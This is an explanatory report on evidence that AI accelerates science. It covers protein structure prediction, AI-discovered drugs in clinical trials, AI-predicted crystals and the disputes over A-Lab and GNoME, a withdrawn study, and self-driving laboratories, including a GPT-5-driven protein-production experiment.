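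Hill and Stein also looked for effects outside structural biology. Before AlphaFold, about 8% of the proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure. AlphaFold's predictions added little for these proteins but gave the rest their first structure. Across 546,646 proteins, basic research on those without an earlier structure rose by 15–40% relative to research on those with one.

The 20% increase is relative to the second group, so the total number of papers may not have risen. If each group would have had 100 papers without AlphaFold, the increase could mean 120 papers on the first group and 100 on the second, or about 109 and 91, which would leave the total unchanged. The result is good evidence that AlphaFold drew biologists towards neglected proteins, but weaker evidence that it sped up biology as a whole.

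Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on proteins with newly predicted structures, measured by published tests of whether possible drugs bind to them, in the first three years. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished. Still, the result suggests that a missing structure was not the main thing stopping companies from pursuing these proteins. Companies may first need to know what the proteins do and whether they contribute to a disease.

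### Success rates in clinical trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests its safety and dose in a small group, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether it seems to work in patients, and phase 3 tests this in a much larger group.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first published analysis of how drugs from AI-focused companies perform. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 such drugs had passed phase 1, according to a summary of the results in *Redefining drug discovery*. Industry averages vary by source, so the table below also includes rough figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

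| Phase | AI-discovered drugs | Historical industry average | FDA's rough figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 80–90% | 40–65% | 70% |
| Phase 2 | About 40% | About 40% | 33% |
| Phase 3 | Too few results | – | 25–30% |

The difference in phase 1 is uncertain because the sample has only 24 drugs. A 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 69% to 96%, and its lower end is close to the FDA's figure for all drugs. A real improvement would still be valuable. If 100 drugs enter trials and 40% of those that pass phase 1 also pass phase 2, raising the phase 1 success rate from 50% to 87.5% would increase the number that reach phase 3 from 20 to 35.

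*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests why the advantage disappears in phase 2. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it. AI seems good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests the biological idea behind the drug, so a well-designed molecule will still fail if its target has little effect on the disease.

The phase 1 results may also be due to the kinds of drugs chosen rather than to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If so, conventional drugs aimed at the same targets might have done just as well. Passing phase 1 also does not guarantee further progress. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports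 that developers dropped DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, after phase 1 despite its favourable safety profile.

### Rentosertib

The strongest example of a drug that came from AI is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Insilico Medicine's software analysed data on gene activity and identified a protein called TNIK as a target. A generative model then designed molecules to block it. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the molecules were meant to bond to one region of TNIK and fill a deep pocket in the protein.

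Insilico took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for preclinical development, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico reports that its average for this kind of work has since fallen to 13 months, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. The time saved is at the start of drug development, which usually takes more than a decade.

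After a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients, with 71 people in China. The researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. The 12-week trial mainly tested safety, and AJMC reported that rates of side effects were similar in all four groups.

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL in those on the placebo, according to MedPath. This is encouraging for a disease in which lung capacity normally declines. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the averages, and 12 weeks is a short time to study a disease that progresses over years.

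A phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer. The first patient received the drug or placebo in September 2026, and the plan is to follow about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

By autumn 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI and IntuitionLabs. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, Takeda's pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches of skin. Its two main phase 3 trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 people (Chovatiya 2026, *Q&A*). After 16 weeks, about 70% of those on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11–13% on a placebo.

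Takeda also tested zasocitinib directly against deucravacitinib, an approved drug with the same target. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reported that after 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. The FDA is due to decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

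Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* presents the drug's design as AI-driven. But Nimbus Therapeutics, the US company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations that calculate how tightly a molecule should bind to its target. AI did not find the target, since other companies were already working on that protein. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's president of research and development, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

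GB-0895, a third advanced candidate, raises the same problem. It is an antibody for severe asthma from the US company Generate Biomedicines, which used AI to make it bind more tightly and last longer in the body. Patients would take it every six months. It is in two phase 3 trials, each designed to enroll 786 people, with main results due in late 2028 or early 2029.

| Drug | Did AI find the target? | What AI did for the molecule | Status in late 2026 |
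|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Yes | Generated and optimised it | Phase 3 |
| GB-0895 | No | Optimised it | Phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib | No | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds, alongside physics simulations | FDA review |

The number of AI-discovered drugs depends greatly on the definition used. IntuitionLabs cites an analysis of 6,147 drugs in clinical development, in which 67 were AI-discovered molecules but only 24 had AI-discovered targets. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports a more recent count of 117 "AI-enabled" treatments from 63 companies, a looser category that could include drugs in which AI played only a small part. FDA approval records cannot settle the count because they do not show whether a company used AI to discover a drug.

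If the definition includes new uses for old drugs, the first approval has already happened. In 2020, the British company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2022. If the definition requires a new molecule but accepts any substantial use of machine learning, zasocitinib could become the first in early 2027. If AI must have both found the target and designed the molecule, rentosertib is the leading candidate, and one of its lead investigators expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3, even if all goes well.

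## AI in the search for new materials

A new crystal does not have to pass a clinical trial, which is a reason to expect AI to speed up the search for materials sooner than the search for drugs. AI has produced more candidates, and public databases now list hundreds of thousands of crystals that should be stable according to calculations. But many of these crystals don't form when chemists try to make them, and others turn out to be variants of known crystals.

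### How the search works

Most of this work concerns inorganic crystals, solids such as oxides and metal alloys whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. The search usually has five steps.

1. Propose a crystal. Software swaps elements in a known crystal or generates a new arrangement of atoms.
2. Estimate its energy. A neural network trained on earlier calculations does this quickly, so researchers can discard most proposals at little cost.
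3. Check the energy of the remaining crystals with density functional theory (DFT). This quantum-mechanical method calculates a crystal's energy from how densely its electrons are spread through it. It is more reliable than the network but much slower.
4. Compare the crystal with its competitors. A crystal is stable only if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming other compounds.
5. Try to make it. A chemist or a robot heats the ingredients together and uses X-rays to identify the product.

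### A worked stability test

Suppose two elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −400 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom relative to the pure elements. Software then proposes a new compound, A₃B.

The four atoms in A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of pure A. The average energy of that mixture is (2 × −400 + 2 × 0) ÷ 4 = −200 meV per atom. If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −220 meV per atom, it is 20 meV per atom below the mixture and should be stable. If DFT gives −150 meV per atom, it is 50 meV per atom above the mixture and could release energy by splitting up.

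For materials made of two elements, a graph can show energy against the proportion of one of them. The lowest energies that any compound or mixture can reach form a boundary on this graph called the convex hull. Compounds on the hull are predicted to be stable. Materials slightly above it sometimes last anyway, as diamond does, although graphite has a lower energy at ordinary pressure.

The result also depends on knowing all the competing compounds. Suppose someone discovers A₂B, with an energy of −350. Twelve atoms of A₃B could then separate into three units of A₂B, which use nine atoms, and three leftover atoms of A. That mixture averages −262.5, so the A₃B that seemed stable at −220 is now 42.5 meV above the hull, even though its own energy hasn't changed.

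Databases often disagree about real compounds for reasons like this. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) compared three large databases. Of 31 candidates listed in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. One compound of yttrium, cobalt and silicon was 43 meV per atom below the hull in one database and 17 meV per atom above it in another.

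The test also describes a crystal at absolute zero, with each element in its own set of positions. But crystals usually form at high temperatures, which favour disorder, so two similar elements may share the same positions at random. Free energy determines which arrangement is stable at a given temperature. At 1,000 °C, mixing two elements in equal parts lowers it by about 76 meV for each atom in the shared positions, which can outweigh the energy advantage of keeping the elements apart. About half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main archive of known crystals, contain some disorder of this kind.

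### GNoME

In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced that GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, had found 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were stable. GNoME's neural network chose which candidates to check with density functional theory. According to Graphcore Research's *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery*, the results then went back into the training data, so the network improved as the search went on. Berkeley Lab says GNoME started from a decade of data and methods developed by the Materials Project, a public database.

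The two counts differ because the new crystals were compared with different sets of materials. Slides by DeepMind's Aykol (2024) describe the 2.2 million as stable relative to the Materials Project. Most of them no longer counted as stable when the new crystals were also compared with one another, as happened to A₃B after the discovery of A₂B.

Even the smaller number is large compared with the roughly 200,000 entries in the archive of known crystals. The DeepMind team said its result expanded the stable materials known to humanity by an order of magnitude. The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri disputed this in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They argued that a predicted material should be credible, new and useful, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

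Their main objection to the crystals' credibility concerned disorder. One entry puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although the two elements are so similar that they would almost certainly mix. Such artificial ordering makes a crystal less symmetrical, and the effect is visible across the whole list of 384,870 entries. The four most common symmetry types on the list, which together account for about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1% of them.

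To test novelty, Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known crystal. Ten is a small sample, but if a quarter of the list had new structures, all ten would match known ones only about 6% of the time. A known structure with different elements can still be a valuable discovery, and Cheetham and Seshadri acknowledge that entirely new structures are rare anyway.

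The evidence on usefulness is weaker still. About 42,000 entries, or 11% of the list, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which few manufacturers could use. DeepMind suggested some compounds that might carry lithium ions in batteries, but Cheetham and Seshadri doubted that these would withstand a battery's voltage. They nevertheless considered the approach sound, because many of the proposed combinations of elements were chemically reasonable.

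GNoME therefore added far more candidates than validated findings. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in this field, reports that AI has identified millions of structures as stable, but that people had made only several hundred of them by the time the review was published.

### MatterGen and the systems of 2026

GNoME looks for stable crystals, and people then have to find uses for them. MatterGen, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, generates crystals intended to have a property the user wants, such as stiffness or magnetism. It starts from random noise, as the protein designer RFdiffusion does, and removes the noise step by step by adjusting the crystal's elements, their positions and its repeating unit.

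In the best-known test, the researchers asked MatterGen for a crystal with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. They made one of its suggestions, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169 gigapascals. This is encouraging for a first attempt, but the tantalum and chromium atoms in the sample were disordered, and Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists had already made the disordered compound in 1971. The experiment is therefore some evidence that MatterGen can target a chosen property, but not that it can find new materials.

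Several systems from 2026 also address how to make a material. *Materealize* (2026) uses a group of AI agents for both design and synthesis, and *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) uses a feedback loop. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (2026) instead uses an agent that wasn't built only for materials. The review *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) describes connecting generative models to automated experiments at scale as an open challenge. Synthesis that requires high temperatures or many steps is particularly hard to automate.

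### The A-Lab dispute

The most prominent attempt to automate the last step of the search was at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the lab's attempt to make 58 target compounds. DFT predicted that 50 were stable and that the other eight were very close to the hull. For 52 of the 58, the team had found no earlier report of synthesis.

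For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five combinations of ingredients, and a second model suggested a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. Other software then identified the compounds in the product. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm used the failed attempts to choose another recipe.

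Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab made 41 of the 58 targets, or 71%, in 17 days. It tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37% of them produced their target. Recipes based on the published literature produced 35 of the 41 targets. The algorithm that learned from failures found recipes for the other six and increased the yield of three more.

Slow reactions were the most common reason for failure, affecting 11 of the 17 missed targets. The researchers obtained two of these targets by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Other failures came from errors in the predictions. DFT wrongly predicted that a well-known compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen was very unstable, which made one target containing the same elements look stable. When the robots tried to make the target, they kept getting the well-known compound.

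The dispute was about what the robots had made. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. If two elements occupy separate positions in the crystal, the pattern may have a few extra peaks that a disordered version, in which they share positions, lacks. These peaks can be very faint. Di Gianluca and colleagues calculated that in two of their samples with iron and cobalt, which differ by one electron, the extra peaks would be at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest peak.

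Just over three months after A-Lab's results appeared, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed all 43 claimed successes, including the two finished by hand, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They concluded that none was a new material. About two-thirds were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Some of the others were better explained as mixtures of known compounds, and a few were correctly identified but not new.

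Leeman and colleagues made two criticisms of the method. First, the team looked for evidence that the target was present but did not adequately test whether known compounds could explain the same pattern. Second, the team treated a compound as new if it was in the Materials Project but not in the archive of known crystals. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds and the archive is incomplete, so a known compound could be mistaken for a new one. Leeman and colleagues still praised the robots and the recipe predictions.

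In an *Author Correction* published in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform", not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes, and reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. The amended result is 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports the same count.

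In their correction, the A-Lab researchers largely concede the point about novelty. But they count partly disordered versions of a target as successes, whereas Leeman and colleagues consider them different materials, so the dispute about identification is not fully settled. A-Lab remains good evidence that robots can run many experiments quickly with little human help, but poor evidence that they have sped up the discovery of new materials.

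### How often predicted crystals form

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida used a stricter standard in their own experiments. They chose 34 candidates on or near the hull from three databases and melted each candidate's elements together with an electric arc. Only eight formed the predicted structure or a close alternative, and chemists had already reported three of those. Ten formed disordered versions, and most of the others separated into several compounds.

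Three of the eight were entirely new compounds, all containing platinum. Two others were less clearly new. One had a known composition but no previously reported structure, and the other had a new composition but a structure already known for the same three elements.

The paper also reviews earlier experiments, whose results vary widely. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, whereas Narayan and colleagues made none of 15. Prein and colleagues made seven of 16, but six of those were already known.

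| Experiment | Candidates tried | Formed | New compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36, including partly disordered products | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

These rates are not directly comparable because the teams chose different kinds of compounds and defined success differently. Gautier and colleagues searched a single chemical family where chemists already have a good sense of which compounds are stable. Their purest products were also at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin for the compounds that formed in Florida.

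Better filtering might raise the success rate. After their experiments, Di Gianluca and colleagues identified 11 candidates that were below the hull in one particular database, that a neural network gave less than a 20% chance of disorder, and whose atoms, a second network predicted, would return to their places after a small push. Eight of these 11 formed, compared with none of the other 23. If that pattern held, a laboratory that tried to make 100 filtered candidates could expect about 73 to form, instead of 24 without the filter. But the researchers found the pattern by looking back at these 34 results, so it needs to be tested on new candidates.

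AI may therefore help more by rejecting bad candidates than by proposing more. It can also help with analysis. The Florida team used several of Anthropic's Claude models to write code, search the literature and fit X-ray patterns, while people made the final decisions about what had formed.

### The withdrawn study of industrial scientists

For several months, the best evidence that AI sped up materials research in practice seemed to be a paper by an MIT doctoral student. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment with 1,018 scientists at a large US company. The company had supposedly given teams access to an AI tool in random order from May 2022, so that scientists with the tool could be compared with those still waiting for it.

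According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the number of product prototypes rose by 17%. The most productive tenth of scientists increased their output by 81%, while the bottom third barely benefited. The paper also claimed that 82% of the scientists had become less satisfied with their work.

On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that the author was no longer at the university. It did not disclose the details of its investigation, citing student privacy. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, had reported their concerns and now said that nobody should rely on its findings. The website that hosted the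 paper then removed it, according to an editor's note from The Atlantic.

A materials scientist gave some reasons for doubt in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on the blog The BS Detector. Few companies employ so many people to discover materials, and fewer still work on such an even spread of metals, biological materials and other types. Nearly every result was clear and statistically significant, which is unusual for an experiment on something as complicated as research. The blogger suspected the data had been invented, but MIT did not say so in its public statement.

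By then, the US Congressional Research Service had used the paper as one of three examples in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), a report for members of Congress. AI helped the most productive workers more in this example, while less experienced workers gained more in the other two. The service removed the example on the day of MIT's statement.

European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde cited the paper in her speech *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025) as evidence that AI helps high performers most in scientific research. She also cited studies of entrepreneurs and investors to support her broader claim about complex work. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists coverage of the paper in The Economist and The Wall Street Journal.

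The most important claim that relied on the paper was that the extra discoveries made with AI lead to more products. Toner-Rodgers reported that later stages of development had not fully blocked the gains, which would have been direct evidence against the view that slow steps limit the benefits of AI. Because the paper has been withdrawn, its figures should not be used as evidence for or against that view, or to estimate how much AI speeds up research.

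### AI-proposed materials in use

As of late 2026, there seems to be no documented case of a company putting a new inorganic crystal proposed by AI into a product or pilot production. The compounds made at A-Lab and in Florida are laboratory samples, and the TaCr₂O₆ from the MatterGen test was a demonstration. A company would also need to know whether a crystal performs well, lasts long enough and can be made cheaply, and the stability test doesn't measure any of these.

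AI may be useful to manufacturers sooner if it improves materials that people already use or study, as the solar-cell line at Peking University is meant to do by adjusting recipes. Cheetham and Seshadri's earlier research supports this approach. Most of the breakthroughs they studied, which included high-temperature superconductors and lithium-ion batteries, came from exploring compounds that chemists already knew, so a newly made crystal might not be put to use until long after its discovery.

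## Robotic laboratories that choose their own experiments

A self-driving laboratory combines robots, which help run experiments faster, with software that learns from each result, which helps reduce the number of experiments needed. Both can shorten the time it takes to reach a result.

Robotic laboratories that choose their own experiments are older than today's language models. The review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* traces the idea to Adam, a machine its designers first described in 2004. By 2009, Adam had proposed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own robots. People later confirmed its conclusions by hand.

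### How one cycle works

SAMPLE, a system from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is a good example of the full cycle. Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024) describe using it to look for heat-tolerant enzymes in *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*. They supplied 34 DNA fragments, which robots could join to make 1,352 different enzymes.

Each cycle starts with a statistical model of the results so far. SAMPLE uses a Gaussian process, which gives every untested enzyme a predicted heat tolerance and a margin of uncertainty. The margin is larger for enzymes that are less similar to those already tested.

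The software then has to choose between exploiting what it has learned, by testing an enzyme that should do well, and exploring, by testing one it knows little about. Bayesian optimisation is a search that uses a model of this kind to make the choice. The formula that scores the options is called an acquisition function. A common one is the upper confidence bound:

score = μ + k × σ

Here μ is the predicted value, σ is the uncertainty and k sets how much weight exploring gets. Suppose k is 2. Enzyme A has a predicted tolerance of 60 °C with an uncertainty of 1 °C, so it scores 62. Enzyme B has a predicted tolerance of 55 °C with an uncertainty of 5 °C, so it scores 65 and the robots test it first. If k were zero, they would test A first.

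This rule works badly when many enzymes don't function at all, because testing a dead enzyme gives the model no data on heat tolerance. Rapp and colleagues therefore added a second prediction, the probability that an enzyme works. They subtracted the lowest predicted tolerance from each enzyme's score, then multiplied the result by this probability. If the lowest prediction is 40 °C, the subtraction leaves A with 22 and B with 25. If A has a 90% chance of working and B has a 50% chance, the final scores are 19.8 and 12.5, so A is tested first. In simulated searches through old data on another enzyme family, the improved rule needed 26 measurements on average, while the standard rule and random choice each needed three to four times as many.

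Next, the robots join the DNA fragments, copy the joined DNA, use it to make the enzyme and heat samples to different temperatures. They measure the temperature at which half of the enzyme permanently stops working within ten minutes. The whole process takes about nine hours. If the DNA is missing or the measurements look wrong, the software marks the test as inconclusive and puts the enzyme back in the queue. Otherwise, it adds the result to the model and the next cycle begins.

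Rapp and colleagues ran four copies of the software. Each started from the same six natural enzymes and chose three enzymes a round for 20 rounds. All four found enzymes that tolerated temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the starting ones did, after searching less than 2% of the possibilities. When people remeasured the best designs with standard methods, the gains were smaller, but two of the four designs still beat the best natural enzyme by nearly 10 °C.

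Luck had a large effect on speed. One copy of the software found heat-tolerant enzymes by round 7, while an identical copy needed 17 rounds. Small errors in measuring the first six enzymes had sent the searches in different directions. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how fast a method is.

### Measuring the gain

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, review two measures of how much this kind of search helps:

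acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs to reach a target ÷ experiments the tested method needs

enhancement factor = best result of the tested method after n experiments ÷ best result of the reference method after n experiments

If a reference method needs 120 experiments to find a solar cell with 20% efficiency and an adaptive method needs 20, the acceleration factor is 120 ÷ 20 = 6. If the reference method's best cell after 20 experiments has an efficiency of 16%, the enhancement factor at that point is 20% ÷ 16% = 1.25.

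Adesiji and colleagues list 33 published acceleration factors, ranging from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. They conclude that self-driving laboratories reach top results six times faster than random sampling. But only 19 of the 33 comparisons were against random sampling, and the results differ considerably when grouped by reference method.

| Reference method | Comparisons | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
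| Random choice | 19 | 2–100 | 5 |
| Grid or other evenly spread sample | 6 | 2.5–61 | 35 |
| Another search algorithm | 6 | 1.4–20 | 6.5 |
| People | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Choosing experiments at random is easy to beat, and few chemists would work that way. Comparisons with people are more relevant to the pace of research, but there are only two, and one compares people with random search. In the other, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, while Bayesian optimisation needed ten.

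With only one variable, such as temperature, people can search well by intuition. The review also describes a harder test, in which Shields and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the 15th the algorithm was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments, it found the best conditions in the dataset, which none of the chemists did.

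More variables make random search much harder. If good results occupy a fifth of each variable's range, a random experiment succeeds one time in five with one variable, but only one time in 625 with four, because all four have to be right at once. An adaptive search can use near misses to choose later experiments, so the number it needs need not grow as quickly. Published acceleration factors tend to rise with the number of variables, but they vary widely. Those for four variables range from 1.4 to 100, and the two for ten variables are 8 and 15.

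The acceleration factor also depends on the target. In one experiment on the toughness of small structures, it was 18 when the target was the best result from a grid of 600 designs, and 56 when the target was the best result the algorithm found.

The enhancement factor over random sampling usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then falls as random sampling catches up. The peak also depends on how much better the best possible material is than the median one. If the difference is only 20%, the factor cannot go much above 1.2, however good the algorithm is. Published peaks range from 1.1 to 23.

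Only seven of the 33 acceleration factors in these benchmarks came from new physical experiments with both methods. The others came from searches through tables of old results or through computer models.

### From fewer experiments to less time

An acceleration factor of 6 doesn't mean that a project takes a sixth of the time. Suppose each experiment in the solar-cell example takes two hours. A chemist would need six weeks to do 120 experiments at four a day, five days a week. The table shows how long a self-driving laboratory would take to do the 20 experiments it needs.

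| Conditions | Days by hand | Days by robot | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots keep office hours | 42 | 7 | 6 times |
| Robots run day and night | 42 | 1.7 | 25 times |
| Same, plus four weeks to set up | 42 | 29.7 | 1.4 times |
| Same, plus two weeks of breakdowns | 42 | 43.7 | None |
| Ten such projects with a single set-up | 420 | 185 | 2.3 times |

Running a laboratory around the clock multiplies the gain, though time lost to set-up and breakdowns can cancel it. The laboratory can spread set-up time over many projects, but breakdowns keep happening.

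Adaptive search is also slower when experiments could run side by side. A random search can put all 120 experiments on one plate and finish in two hours. An adaptive search that waits for each result before choosing the next experiment uses a sixth of the materials but takes 40 hours. Many laboratories compromise by choosing experiments in batches, as SAMPLE did with three per round.

The Wisconsin study shows how much slower a robotic laboratory can be in practice than in principle. Each round took about ten hours in the remote laboratory that the team used, so 20 rounds would take just over eight days of continuous running. They took almost six months because of late deliveries, robot malfunctions and restocking.

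Rapp and colleagues estimated that people might need 6–12 months for similar experiments, and that SAMPLE could finish in two months with better planning. The OECD cites this study as having demonstrated results three to six times faster than human researchers, a figure that probably comes from dividing the first estimate by the second. The study did not test SAMPLE against a human team. Based on the time SAMPLE actually took, it was between one and two times as fast as the estimate for people.

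The task was also fairly easy. Rapp and colleagues acknowledge that for some kinds of test, a laboratory could measure all 1,352 enzymes. They expect the approach to extend to much larger searches, where testing everything would be impossible and choosing experiments well would matter more.

### What language models add

Bayesian optimisation chooses among options that people have defined. Someone still has to pick the ingredients, write the robots' instructions and work out why a result looks strange. Language-model agents can take over some of this work.

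ChemCrow, which connects a language model to 18 chemistry tools, has planned and carried out selected syntheses within a workflow designed by experts, according to the survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). The survey concludes that language models "inherit rather than replace" the engineering that automated laboratories need.

AI can also write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory equipment. Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, tested an agent that turns a scientist's request in ordinary English into a protocol, checks it and corrects errors. It succeeded on the first attempt 97% of the time. However, the three laboratories were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how well the protocols would work with spills or worn parts.

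Agents can also shorten set-up, which was the largest delay for the single project in the example above. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to control laboratory instruments. The company reports that the standard cuts the time to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Using it, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran experiments on how cells or molecules respond to different doses about three times faster than before.

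Error handling is less mature. An agent at QuEra, a quantum computing company, wrote a controller that restores a laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. But when protein samples foamed at the drug company Genentech, Anthropic's model Claude treated the resulting errors as software bugs until researchers pointed out the physical cause. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) also describes robust fault recovery as still immature.

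It is less clear that language models choose experiments better than ordinary optimisation software. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes tests of agents at ARIA, a British research funding agency. In one simulated task, the agents had to find a good mixture of 40 compounds while paying for each experiment beyond the first 15. Surprisingly, agents did not automatically do much better when they could write code or carry over lessons from earlier attempts.

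The agents also used code very differently. When they could write it, Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged about 159 experiments and found the best materials on average, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged about 35. Which agent is better therefore depends on what an experiment costs. Newer models may well do better, since both of these were several months old by December 2026 and the same researchers had seen rapid improvement from one model to the next in a related test.

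### GPT-5 and the robots at Ginkgo Bioworks

The largest published experiment of this kind in 2026 paired OpenAI's GPT-5 with a robotic laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the system cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%.

The method, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells rather than inside living cells. Scientists add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so the robots could use each mixture's brightness to measure how much protein it had made.

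GPT-5 designed plates that each held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each mixture. Software rejected any design the robots could not carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and sent back the results. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes and designed the next batch. Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory ran 480 plates. Only two had fundamental design flaws, one caused by an error in converting units.

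The best new recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, down from the previous record of $698, set by Olsen and colleagues in 2025. A litre of the old mixture cost $1,676 and produced about 2.4 grams, while a litre of the new one works out at about $1,280 and produced about 3.0 grams. The cheaper mixture alone would have lowered the cost to roughly $535 per gram, and the higher yield accounts for the rest of the reduction.

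It is hard to tell how much GPT-5 contributed to this. Most of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, which together made up over 90% of the old cost. The paper's methods list these lower amounts as standard for all reactions, so this saving apparently came from the set-up, not from GPT-5. The old recipe's figures also come from Olsen and colleagues' paper, so differences between the two laboratories may explain some of the increase in yield.

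The largest improvement came in the fourth round, just after the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the existing record. Ginkgo's scientists had also switched to a better DNA design and improved the cell extract. With so many changes at once, nobody can separate their effects. Michael Jewett, whose team set the old record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his team's (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*).

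There is better evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful chemical knowledge. Before it had seen the earlier paper, it suggested replacing some expensive building blocks of RNA with cheaper precursors. The same substitution had been central to Jewett's record.

People chose the problem, wrote all the robots' protocols and prepared the ingredients. They also reformulated several ingredients after GPT-5 flagged that identical mixtures were giving very different results. The winning figure of $422 came from tests people ran by hand in small tubes, where the reaction gets more oxygen than on the robots' plates. The same recipe made only about a tenth as much protein on those plates.

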